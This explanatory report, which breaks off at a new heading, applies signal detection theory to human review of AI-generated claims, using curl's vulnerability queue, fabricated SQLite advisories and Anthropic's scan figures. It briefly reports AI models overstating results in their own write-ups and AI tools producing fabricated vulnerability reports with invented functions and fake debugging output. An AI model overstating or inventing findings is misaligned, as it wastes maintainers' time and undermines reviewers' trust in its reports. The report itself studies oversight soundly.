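# How falling base rates of genuine findings affect human review of AI-generated claims

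## What is a base rate, and what does it mean to miss a genuine finding?

AI systems now produce many claims that people have to check, including mathematical proofs, research results, reports of security holes in software, and warnings that another AI system has misbehaved. A reviewer reads each claim and accepts or rejects it. How well this works depends partly on the reviewer and partly on the claims. When only a small share of them are genuine findings, the work starts to resemble other searches for rare things, such as screening baggage for weapons or reading mammograms for cancer.

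Suppose a reviewer at a software project has 100 vulnerability reports to check, all written by AI systems. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Each report is a *claim*, a statement submitted for review as a finding. Five of the 100 are *genuine findings*, meaning that the flaw exists and is the kind of flaw the report describes. The other 95 are *false claims*, which include both invented flaws and real but harmless bugs reported as security holes. The *base rate* is the share of claims that are genuine findings, here 5%. Researchers who study medical or baggage screening call it *prevalence* and measure it as the share of screened cases that contain a target.

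The reviewer works through the queue, accepts nine reports and rejects 91.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine finding | 4 (hits) | 1 (miss) | 5 |
| False claim | 5 (false acceptances) | 90 (correct rejections) | 95 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

A *miss* is a genuine finding that the reviewer rejects or, in screening work, a target that the screener overlooks. A *false acceptance* is a false claim that the reviewer accepts, known in screening studies as a false alarm or false positive. The rows of the table give *sensitivity*, the share of genuine findings that the reviewer accepts (4 of 5, or 80%), and *specificity*, the share of false claims that the reviewer rejects (90 of 95, or about 95%). The left-hand column gives *precision*, the share of accepted claims that are genuine (4 of 9, or 44%). Precision, known in medicine as positive predictive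 value, depends on the base rate as well as on the reviewer.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer's performance in a queue like this one. The reviewer got 94 out of 100 decisions right, but someone who rejected every report unread would have got 95 right.

Misses are also harder to discover than false acceptances. A developer who tries to fix a falsely accepted flaw will usually find that there is nothing to fix. But people seldom go back to rejected reports, so the project may learn of a miss only when another researcher finds the same flaw or an attacker uses it. The project therefore cannot fill in the top row of the table from its own records. One remedy is the *planted case*, a case with a known answer inserted into the normal queue to test or train reviewers. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use a related method in a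 commercial test of how well people work with AI. They first told the AI model to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials. It refused, and sometimes revealed the planned error by explaining why, so code now inserts errors into the AI's draft after the model has replied. In the vulnerability queue, the planted case would have to be a real flaw, already confirmed and written up to look like the other reports.

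Few reviewers give every report equal attention. *Triage* is the quick sorting of claims to decide which get full review and in what order. Reviewers also have to stop working on each report at some point, perhaps after twenty minutes of failing to reproduce a crash. In research on visual search, the *quitting threshold* is the point at which a searcher gives up and answers "nothing here". Reviewers who quit early miss genuine findings because they never get to the available evidence. Some claims, such as a very long proof, may be too difficult for any reviewer to judge reliably unaided. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods for judging such work, often with AI assistance.

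### Two curves and a movable line

The reviewer may have rejected one of the five genuine findings because it looked just like the false ones, or because it looked fairly convincing but the reviewer wanted more than that before accepting any finding. These problems need different remedies, and we can't tell from the 80% sensitivity figure which one occurred.

Psychologists first used signal detection theory to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. The tutorial *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection, jury verdicts, medical diagnosis and industrial inspection among the theory's later uses. The theory can be pictured as two bell curves on a horizontal axis that shows how convincing a report looks to the reviewer. The left curve represents false claims and the right curve represents genuine findings. The curves overlap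 because some false reports are persuasive and some genuine ones are badly written. A vertical line crosses the overlap, and the reviewer accepts reports to the right of it and rejects those to the left.

*Discriminability*, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the curves in standard deviations. It measures how different genuine and false claims look to this reviewer. Psychologists often call it "sensitivity", which is easily confused with the medical sense of the word above. The vertical line is the *criterion*, the amount of evidence the reviewer requires before accepting a claim. Each curve has the same area whether it represents five reports or 95, so the figure doesn't show the base rate. The base rate could affect d' or the criterion only by changing how the reviewer judges claims.

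The formula is

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-acceptance rate),

where the hit rate is another name for sensitivity, and z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.842 and 5% becomes −1.645. The reviewer above accepted 80% of the genuine findings and about 5% of the false claims, so d' is 0.842 + 1.645, or about 2.49. MRC CBU's *Magnitudes of dprimes for true positives and false positive rates*, a lookup table from a Cambridge brain-research unit, gives the same value. A d' of 0 would mean that the reviewer could not tell the two kinds of report apart at all.

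The reviewer's criterion can move while their skill stays the same, with d' at 2.49. If the reviewer lowers the criterion to the point where the two curves cross, the hit rate rises to 89%, and false acceptances rise from about 5 to about 10 of the 95. If the reviewer instead raises it to the peak of the right-hand curve, false acceptances fall to fewer than one in the whole queue, but the reviewer misses half of the genuine findings. The usual measure of the criterion's position, c, is its distance from the crossing point, and a positive c means the reviewer leans towards rejection. In the original example, c is about +0.40.

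People do change how much evidence they require without gaining or losing skill. Stanislaw and Todorov describe how radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find that they classified the same X-rays differently. It turned out that they disagreed partly because their criteria differed. Radiologists were then told to triage the images by going through all of them with a lenient criterion and re-examining the positives with a strict one. Juries likewise become more or less willing to convict depending on how reasonable doubt is defined, without getting better at telling the guilty from the innocent.

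AI assistance can also shift the criterion. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some explored the evidence with an AI tool that made no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups. But c was lower by 0.19 to 0.34 in the groups that saw recommendations, meaning that these people wanted less evidence before saying yes. People who knew more about the task had a higher d', but their criterion was no different. The experiment is good evidence that the criterion can shift without a significant change in d'. However, the participants were online volunteers doing word puzzles, and it's unclear how far the results apply to security engineers.

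The formula assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov note that d' is independent of the criterion only under these assumptions, and that testing them requires graded ratings from reviewers, because plain accept-or-reject decisions can't show whether they hold. Equal width seems doubtful for vulnerability reports, since false ones presumably range from nonsense to near misses.

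Small numbers are a more immediate problem. If the reviewer had accepted all five genuine findings, the hit rate would be 100% and its z-score would be infinite. A standard correction adds half a case to each count of acceptances and one case to each total. With that correction, the estimate of d' is 2.25 for a reviewer who accepts four of the five and 2.96 for one who accepts all five. Because a single report can change the estimate this much, it is hard to measure how good reviewers are in a project with few genuine findings.

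### Rare findings and rare errors

Falling base rates of genuine findings are a problem in settings like the vulnerability queue, where most claims are false and reviewers are trying to catch the rare genuine finding. Much of the research on people checking AI output is about a situation that looks similar but is nearly the reverse, where a competent AI assistant's output is mostly sound and people are trying to catch the rare error.

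*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example of the second, in which an AI reviewer checks a financial brief drafted by another AI. Looking up a line takes three minutes and missing an error loses ten hours, so checking every line is worthwhile only when the stated error rate is above 4.5%. The vulnerability queue has a similar figure, 5%, but it is the share of the output that is good, not the share that is wrong.

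Studies also differ in what they call a hit or a false alarm. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models audit restaurant recommendations, half of them correct and half containing a planted error. Each recommendation came with an account of how it had been checked, and the researchers varied how detailed that account was. Since the target was an error, a "hit" in their paper means rejecting bad work, and a "false alarm" means rejecting good work. The auditors caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. As the accounts grew more detailed, however, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96% of them, while the two Anthropic models barely changed. The paper counts these rejections as false alarms, but for someone searching a queue for the few good items, they are misses. *Beyond AI advice*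 (2026), which models how people take advice from AI, uses the convention that suits the queue. It treats correct advice as the thing to detect, so a positive criterion means a general tendency to reject.

Both situations involve rarity. The *prevalence effect* is the rise in misses, usually with a fall in false alarms, when targets become rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found it among people labelling cases for AI training. In one of its experiments, people tended to mistake the rare kind of case for the common kind. When 10% of the cases were targets, individual labellers missed more than half of them, and when 90% were targets, labellers wrongly flagged more than half of the non-targets.

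That much should carry over from rare errors to rare findings. Other results from the study of AI errors may not, and some would probably mislead us about rare findings. People who check mostly sound output may come to defer to it, which is called automation bias. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions and became markedly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. A reviewer who has just read ninety false vulnerability reports has had the opposite experience, so it would be a mistake to infer from the radiologists that this reviewer is too trusting.

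### Oversight as signal detection

Treating human oversight of AI as a detection problem is fairly recent. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argued that oversight can't be effective unless people reliably detect errors, and proposed using signal detection theory to study people's ability to detect errors separately from their readiness to report them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, built this into a general framework that divides oversight into monitoring, which is the signal detection part, and intervention. Overseers gather cues until the evidence warrants intervening, and their success depends on whether the right cues are available and whether they notice them and read them correctly. Both papers mainly treat errors and risks as the target, but the framework applies easily when the target is a genuine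 finding. For the vulnerability reviewer, the cues might be a crash log or a working exploit, and intervening means accepting the report and getting the flaw fixed.

The two curves leave out much of the reviewer's job. Gaube and colleagues put most of the rest under intervention, where they list the overseer's authority, skills and willingness to act, along with the time and effort that acting takes. Some of these factors can still be represented as a change in the criterion. A reviewer who expects blame for every false acceptance, but none for a miss that nobody will notice, has a reason to adopt a stricter criterion and demand more evidence. Management can also create pressure through productivity targets, which Gaube and colleagues say can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. In a queue of mostly false claims, a target for reports closed per day would presumably reward quick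 rejection.

Limited review time is harder to account for. Suppose a proper check takes an hour and the reviewer has 30 hours. If the reviewer reads the 100 reports in no particular order, three or four of the five genuine findings will probably be among the 70 left unread. Those findings are lost just as if the reviewer had rejected them, but they appear in no cell of the table, and a d' calculated from the 30 reports the reviewer read could look excellent.

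Authority doesn't fit at all. The EDPS gives the example of the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Even perfect discriminability among the group's members would not have changed the grades. Similarly, if a vulnerability reviewer accepts a genuine report but cannot persuade anyone to write the patch, the decision counts as a hit even though the vulnerability remains unfixed.

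## Is the share of genuine findings among AI claims falling?

The share of genuine findings fell by about two-thirds in 2025 in the queue with the best public record, then recovered within months. In other collections of AI claims, the share ranges from almost zero to over 90%, partly because people disagree about what counts as genuine.

### The curl project

The queue belongs to curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet that runs inside phones, cars, televisions and many online services. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads it, publishes figures on the security reports it receives. In April 2019 the project began a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting real vulnerabilities through the HackerOne platform. Six years later it had received 520 reports, according to Stenberg's *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in*. The security team had confirmed 78 of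 them (15%) as vulnerabilities. Another 104 described real bugs that were not security holes. The team had labelled only 11 reports "AI slop", its term for plausible nonsense from a language model.

The share then dropped, and by early July 2025 only about 5% of that year's submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) summarises a talk in which Stenberg said the share had fallen from one real report in six to one in 20 or 30. One of his favourite examples was a May 2025 report about curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol. The report included a demonstration program and output from a debugging session, but the session was fake and the function it described as faulty did not exist in curl. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time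 on it.

The 5% covers all submissions, not just those written by AI. The team could identify only about a fifth of the reports as AI slop, though Stenberg often suspected AI in the rest. The 5% may also understate how many good reports reached the project. In the December 20 issue of his newsletter *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2025) counted twelve HackerOne submissions in one week, none of them confirmed, but the team also received a stream of good reports that week, some by email.

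AI tools did much better when used carefully. That autumn the team worked through 809 potential issues from two AI code scanners, ZeroPath and Aisle. Stenberg (2025) reports in the October 17 issue of *Daniel's week* that about 15% were real problems, which the team fixed. Many of those were probably ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities, so the figure isn't comparable with the bounty's 15%. Still, the result makes it hard to blame the bounty's low share of genuine reports on AI itself. Anyone hoping for a reward could ask a chatbot for a vulnerability and submit whatever it produced.

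The curl project asked reporters to declare their use of AI, banned offenders and shamed them in public. None of this stopped the reports, and the project closed its bounty at the end of January 2026. After a brief move to another platform, curl returned to HackerOne on March 1 without the rewards. By then the number of reports had fallen substantially, as Stenberg noted in the *Category Archives* of his blog.

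By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all of them showed signs of AI use. Yet the confirmed rate was back at 15–16%, level with 2024 or slightly above it (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). In late May, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that more than one report was arriving per day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

It's hard to say why the quality recovered. Removing the bounty payments presumably drove off some careless reporters, and the models also got better at finding flaws. When Stenberg polled other open-source projects, people from more than twenty, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, described the same rise in volume and quality. This suggests that better models were the reason, since curl's bounty can't have affected all those projects. But he called the poll unscientific, and people who recognised the trend were probably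 more likely to answer.

### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

The confirmed rate has recovered, but it does not reflect a large change among the other 85% of reports. In the bounty years, 15% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities and 20% described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities, so 35% described something real. Most of the rest were wrong. Stenberg said that by April 2026 the share of real bugs that were not vulnerabilities was significantly higher, though he gave no exact figure, and that made-up reports were no longer a problem.

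A real bug wrongly reported as a security hole is still a false claim, but it is much harder to dismiss than an invented function, because the code does misbehave and the reviewer has to work out whether an attacker could exploit it. The bell curve for false claims has presumably moved closer to the one for genuine claims.

The most publicised example is a scan of curl's source code by Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic initially withheld from the public because of its skill at finding security flaws. In May 2026 someone with access ran the scan and sent Stenberg the results. The scan covered 178,000 lines and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of checking, the curl team upheld one, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about, and the last was a bug but not a vulnerability. Five claims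 are too few to estimate a rate. But the same scan listed about twenty bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. Mythos seems to have been good at finding bugs in curl and much worse at identifying which were vulnerabilities.

A later batch fits that description. A security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and produced 22 issues. The team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability when Stenberg (2026) described the work in the June 12 issue of *Daniel's week*. By October, Stenberg saw a clear trend in which many new reports came from AI models that had found strange sequences or combinations of curl's options. These did something unexpected, but hardly anyone would ever use them.

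AI-assisted reports are still worth reading, because some identify serious vulnerabilities. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, using the company's new OSS Scanner, reported one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, a memory error that could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine.

Even experts on the code must also use judgment to decide whether a bug is a vulnerability. In the April 18 issue of *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) described confirming a seventh vulnerability for the next release and then deciding it was just a bug.

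### Invented flaws elsewhere

Fabricated claims still appeared in some places. In July 2026 a new account on the code-hosting site GitHub published a batch of security advisories, many of them about SQLite, a widely used database engine. The reported flaws had received CVE numbers, the identifiers in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The US National Vulnerability Database rated several as critical, and the software company Red Hat at first gave one the maximum severity score of 10.

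*SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company JFrog compared six SQLite advisories with the source code of the versions named, compiled the official releases and ran each advisory's demonstration. None of the demonstrations caused a crash. One advisory attributed the bug to a function that did not yet exist in the version it named. Another cited lines 3,555 and 3,575 of a 2,706-line file. In a wider audit of 55 advisories from the same account, JFrog judged that 54 were completely fabricated and one contained a real bug.

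JFrog looked into this account because its claims seemed suspicious, so we can't use the 2% figure to estimate how common fabrication is in the whole catalogue. The case does show that a fabricated claim can be published. According to Berger, no step between submission and publication requires anyone to reproduce the bug.

Google had a similar problem with its bug bounty for its own open-source software, which includes the programming language Go. On October 1, 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through that program. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google as saying that automated submissions had risen and that the "vast majority" were not valid. Google gave no counts and promised an update in early 2027. If its description is accurate, its reviewers in autumn 2026 had a queue roughly like curl's in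 2025, while curl's reviewers now saw few invented reports. The difference may be partly due to payment, since Google was still paying for reports and curl was not.

### A programme where most claims hold up

Anthropic's own figures are much higher. The company uses Mythos and other Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, and has six outside security firms reproduce the results. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate findings as of November 2. The firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 6,009 of them (94.2%) valid.

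These firms work for Anthropic and have reviewed only 17% of the candidates, giving priority to those that look most severe. The rest have no published rate. Anthropic has also sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without this check, some at the maintainers' request, and warns that these may include false positives.

The definition of a valid finding matters even more. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings in the true positive rate. "Won't fix" findings are real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to address, for instance because the software isn't meant to withstand that kind of attack. Stenberg's team would probably call many of those "just a bug". In the Mythos scan of curl, the team upheld one of the five claimed vulnerabilities, but two of the five described real bugs. Part of the gap between Anthropic's 94% and curl's 15–16%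 may therefore come from what each side counts as valid. We can't say how large that part is, because the two figures also cover different software and different reporters.

Severity ratings show a similar gap. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% valid, but agreed that the flaw was high or critical in only 62.4% of cases. The second figure is the relevant one when the claim is that a vulnerability is serious.

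The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust the programme's early results without seeing the details, and that almost none of the vulnerabilities had patches. By November maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 that Anthropic had reported to them, about 12%. Anthropic calls patches a more reliable measure than the true positive rate, though a slow one. The low figure is weak evidence against the findings, since overworked maintainers leave real flaws unpatched too. Anthropic now publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later check that it has not changed the details. In November it lowered some of its totals after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated one another.

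### Mathematics and research

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google system on 700 of Paul Erdős's mathematical problems that a public website listed as open. They used AI to discard the weaker answers and gave the rest to mathematicians. Of 200 answers the mathematicians graded, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 correctly answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The others typically relied on a reading of the problem that made it trivial.

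These answers resemble curl's real bugs that are not vulnerabilities, because the reasoning is sound but the result isn't the finding it appears to be. The sample dates from late 2025 and models have since become far better at mathematics, so the 6.5% is weak evidence about current systems. It was also measured after an AI filter had removed the weaker answers.

| Sample | Real or correct in some sense | Genuine as claimed |
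|---|---|---|
| curl bounty, first six years | 35% | 15% |
| curl reports, April 2026 | no figure given | 15–16% |
| Mythos scan of curl, May 2026 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Anthropic findings rated high or critical, May 2026 | 90.6% | 62.4% |
| Advisories audited by JFrog, July 2026 | 1 of 55 | at most 1 of 55 |
| Answers to Erdős problems, late 2025 | 31.5% | 6.5% |

Evidence on AI research results is much thinner. Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) had agents work on two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished. The agents handled all of the engineering, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both results. The research group Epoch AI (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. One model achieved 15% of the human method's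 gain and another 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. These studies covered only a few attempts at hard tasks, so they can't supply a base rate for AI research claims in general. The overstated write-ups do suggest that reviewers shouldn't take a model's own summary as evidence that a finding is genuine.

### Share, number and workload

The share of genuine findings can fall without their number falling. In the first six years of its bug bounty, curl received about 1.7 reports a week, and roughly one genuine report every four weeks. In the first half of 2025 it received about two a week, of which 5% were genuine, or one every ten weeks, so both the share and the number had fallen. By late May 2026 it was receiving at least seven a week. If April's confirmed rate of 15–16% still held, about 1.1 of those were genuine, which is about the same share as in the bounty's first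 six years but more than four times as many genuine reports per week. Even if the share had fallen to 10%, seven reports a week would have included 0.7 genuine ones, nearly three times the number in those years.

The annual totals have also grown. In late May Stenberg expected curl to reach thirty published vulnerabilities for 2026 before midyear and at least sixty by the end of the year. The bounty had taken more than six years to produce 81. Some of the 2026 vulnerabilities may have come from the project's own scans, so the two totals aren't perfectly comparable. The 2026 vulnerabilities also tend to be less serious than earlier ones, according to Stenberg's October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026).

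In July 2025, each report occupied three or four members of the curl security team for half an hour to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. At two reports a week, that is 3 to 24 hours of work a week. At seven, the approximate weekly rate in May 2026, it would be 10.5 to 84 hours, even if each report took no longer than before.

Better reports probably take longer to review. Stenberg writes in his slides that the work takes "hours to days per issue" and that higher-quality reports need more of it. A reviewer can often reject a fabricated report by searching for a function and finding that it doesn't exist, although this isn't always quick, as the HTTP/3 report shows. With a real bug, the team has to work out what the code does, whether any application would use it that way, and how much harm could follow. If the team confirms a vulnerability, it must also write a patch,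 find out when the flaw first appeared, and publish an advisory. The time spent per confirmed finding may still have fallen since 2025, because a much larger share of reports now leads to one.

Producing claims costs much less. The same slides quote the company Contrast Security as saying that an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. An engineer who spent half an hour on each finding would need 1,780 hours to review them all.

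The curl team could not keep up with vulnerability reports, so it refused all of them in July 2026. Since late October it has handled less serious ones in public, hoping that other people will help. Maintainers' limited time has also affected Anthropic, which wrote in its May update that some maintainers had asked it to report vulnerabilities more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

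### Genuine reports that reviewers reject

The confirmed rate is the share of claims that reviewers accept, so it doesn't show how many genuine claims they reject. Suppose 15 of 100 claims are genuine, and reviewers reject four of those and accept no false ones. The confirmed rate is 11%, the same as if only 11 claims had been genuine and reviewers had judged every claim correctly.

A team that becomes stricter about what counts as genuine can make the share of genuine findings appear to fall even when the reports haven't changed. This may be happening at curl. When Stenberg announced the October policy change, he wrote that he aimed to decline more reports on the grounds that the flaws do not hurt any real users. The policy may be sensible, since every published vulnerability creates work for security teams around the world. But it changes which reports count as genuine, so the confirmed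 rates before and after won't measure quite the same thing.

Appeals provide a little evidence about wrongful rejections. In February 2026 a reporter whose claim curl had rejected took the case to MITRE, the organisation that oversees the CVE catalogue. The bug was real, and the team had fixed it, but an attacker could exploit it only under a series of very unlikely conditions. MITRE upheld the rejection in June. This was the first such dispute since curl gained the right to assign its own CVE numbers, and curl had published 57 vulnerabilities in that time. This record is mildly reassuring, but most people whose reports are rejected probably never appeal.

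MITRE's handling of the SQLite batch is less reassuring. On the day JFrog published its analysis, MITRE appeared to have rejected all of the account's CVEs, according to *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list. If those CVEs included the one advisory with a real bug, MITRE rejected it along with the fabricated ones, and without JFrog's audit of all 55 we would have no reason to suspect this.

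## What does a lower base rate do if reviewers stay equally skilled?

When the share of genuine reports at curl fell from about 15% to 5%, the results of the team's reviews would have changed even if its reviewers had stayed equally skilled. The effect depends on what "equally skilled" means. A reviewer might keep accepting the same proportion of genuine findings and the same proportion of false claims, in which case false claims make up a growing share of what they accept as the base rate falls. Another reviewer might be just as good at telling the two apart (the same d') but require more evidence because genuine findings are rarer. This keeps false claims to a fairly small share of what they accept, but they reject most of the genuine findings.

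### A reviewer who does not change

Take again the reviewer with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of about 95%. Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis into the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, gives this reviewer's precision at any base rate. With p for the base rate,

precision = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)).

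The table applies it to 1,000 claims at four base rates, with counts rounded to whole claims.

| Base rate | Genuine findings accepted | Genuine findings missed | False claims accepted | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 25 | 94% | 87.5% | 50% |
| 15% | 120 | 30 | 43 | 74% | 92.8% | 85% |
| 5% | 40 | 10 | 48 | 46% | 94.3% | 95% |
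| 1% | 8 | 2 | 50 | 14% | 94.9% | 99% |

The number of false acceptances only doubles from the top row to the bottom. Precision drops so far mainly because so few genuine findings are left to accept.

Accuracy rises over the same range, even though a growing share of the accepted claims are false. This is because the reviewer is better at rejecting false claims than at accepting genuine ones, and false claims come to make up nearly the whole queue. At a 1% base rate, someone who rejected everything unread would be 99% accurate, four points better than the reviewer. The two strategies tie at a base rate of one in 17, or about 5.9%. The reviewer is 16 times as likely to accept a genuine finding as a false claim (80% against 5%), so at that base rate an accepted claim is equally likely to be genuine or false. Below it, each acceptance is more likely to be wrong than right, and a person who cared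 only about the number of correct decisions would do better to reject everything.

Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, describe a commercial AI tool, cleared by regulators, that is used to detect blood clots in the lungs on scans doctors ordered for other reasons. It has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. In a hospital where 3% of scans show such a clot, its accuracy is 95%, but 63% of the scans it flags are false alarms. Studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly use samples in which about half the patients have the disease, because a lower prevalence would require a very large sample. At that prevalence of about half, about 95% of the tool's flags would be correct. A hospital that bought it based on such a study could find that most of its flags were wrong, even if the study's results were reported accurately.

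Klontzas and colleagues recommend the F1 score over accuracy when targets are rare. F1 combines precision with sensitivity and ignores correct rejections, so many easy negatives can't inflate it. For the reviewer in the table, it falls from 0.86 at a 50% base rate to 0.24 at 1%. The drop is a good warning that a larger share of accepted claims are false, but a manager who used F1 to appraise the reviewer would see a steep decline even though the reviewer's skill had not changed.

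A specificity of 95% is realistic for a good detector. In *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2025) pooled studies of commercial AI systems that look for bleeding in the brain and found a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The figures are harder to determine for people checking AI claims, since their misses mostly go unrecorded.

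When genuine findings are rare, specificity matters much more to precision than sensitivity does. If the reviewer in the table caught every genuine finding at a 1% base rate, precision would rise only from 14% to 17%. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% instead would bring precision to 45%.

### A reviewer who asks for more evidence

If 19 in 20 reports are false, even a fairly convincing one is probably false, so a reviewer who knows this has good reason to require stronger evidence than before. Landy derives how much stronger the evidence should be in *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter.

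Put the peak of the curve for false claims at 0 and the peak of the curve for genuine findings at d'. Let x be how convincing a report looks, in standard deviations. At any x, the height of the genuine curve divided by the height of the false curve is

likelihood ratio = e^(d'x − d'²/2).

This is how many times more often genuine findings look that convincing than false claims do. Multiplying it by p/(1 − p), the odds that a report is genuine before anyone reads it, gives the odds after reading. To get as many decisions right as possible, the reviewer should accept whenever these final odds are better than even, which happens when the likelihood ratio is greater than (1 − p)/p. Taking natural logarithms and solving for x gives the best place for the criterion:

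x = d'/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d'.

The cutoff x is the sum of d'/2, the point where the two curves cross, and a second term that is zero at a 50% base rate and grows as genuine findings become rarer. The reviewer misses the genuine findings that fall to the left of x. For a reviewer with a d' of 2, the results are as follows.

| Base rate | Best criterion, x | Genuine findings missed | False claims accepted | Precision | Accuracy |
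|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 16% | 16% | 84% | 84.1% |
| 15% | 1.87 | 45% | 3.1% | 76% | 90.7% |
| 5% | 2.47 | 68% | 0.7% | 71% | 96.0% |
| 1% | 3.30 | 90% | 0.05% | 67% | 99.0% |

At a base rate of 5%, this reviewer accepts about 22 of every 1,000 reports. Sixteen of those are genuine, and the reviewer rejects another 34 genuine findings. Precision never falls below two-thirds, so anyone who looked only at the accepted reports would think the process was working well. At 1%, the reviewer accepts one or two reports per thousand and makes about 0.5 more correct decisions per thousand than rejecting everything would.

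### How much worse is a miss?

Accuracy weights misses and false acceptances equally, but in many settings one is clearly worse than the other. In Landy's example of an airport baggage screener, a false alarm annoys a passenger, while a miss could let a bomb onto a plane. The harm a miss could do is a reason to use a lenient criterion for flagging bags, despite the rarity of bombs, which favors a strict one.

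Both considerations fit in the same formula. Let k be the number of times worse a miss is than a false acceptance. (Strictly, k compares what the project gains by accepting a genuine finding instead of rejecting it with what it gains by rejecting a false claim instead of accepting it.) The best criterion is then

x = d'/2 + (ln((1 − p)/p) − ln k) / d'.

At a base rate of 5%, (1 − p)/p is 19, so a k of 19 exactly cancels the effect of rarity. The criterion returns to the crossing point and, with a d' of 2, misses return to 16%. If a miss is only ten times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should miss 25% of genuine findings, and if it is five times as bad, 37%. At a base rate of 1%, k would have to be 99 to bring misses back to 16%.

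In a queue of 1,000 reports with a 5% base rate, moving from a k of 1 to a k of 19 recovers about 26 genuine findings but adds about 144 false acceptances. That is an average of five or six false acceptances per finding recovered, but the number rises with k, reaching 19 for the last finding.

Whether a miss is 19 times as bad depends on the finding. For a flaw that lets a malicious server run code on people's machines, 19 seems far too low. For an odd combination of curl's options that hardly anyone would use, a miss might do less harm than a false acceptance, given the work that each published vulnerability creates. A single k for the whole queue has to be an average, and a project that underestimates it will set its criterion further from the best one than a project that overestimates it by the same amount. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal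 detection perspectives*, show this with a commuter who decides each morning whether to cycle or drive, and who minds heavy rain more than light rain. If a soaking becomes worse by some amount, the commuter's best criterion moves less than if it becomes milder by the same amount. In the vulnerability queue, with a d' of 2, reducing k from 19 to 1 moves the criterion by 1.47, whereas increasing it by the same 18 points, to 37, moves it by only 0.33.

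A reviewer who keeps the same criterion as the base rate falls is treating misses as increasingly bad relative to false acceptances, probably without realising it. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, that criterion is the best one at a 50% base rate only if a false acceptance is nearly three times as bad as a miss. At 5% it is the best one only if a miss is about seven times as bad as a false acceptance, and at 1% only if a miss is about 37 times as bad.

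Some standard performance measures also imply how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The Youden index, which researchers often use to choose a cut-off for a medical test, gives equal weight to sensitivity and specificity. Maximising it puts the criterion at the crossing point whatever the base rate, which amounts to treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm at a 5% base rate and 99 times as bad at 1%. Klontzas and colleagues advise against using the index uncritically, because equal weighting rarely makes sense in clinical practice.

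### What a rising miss rate proves

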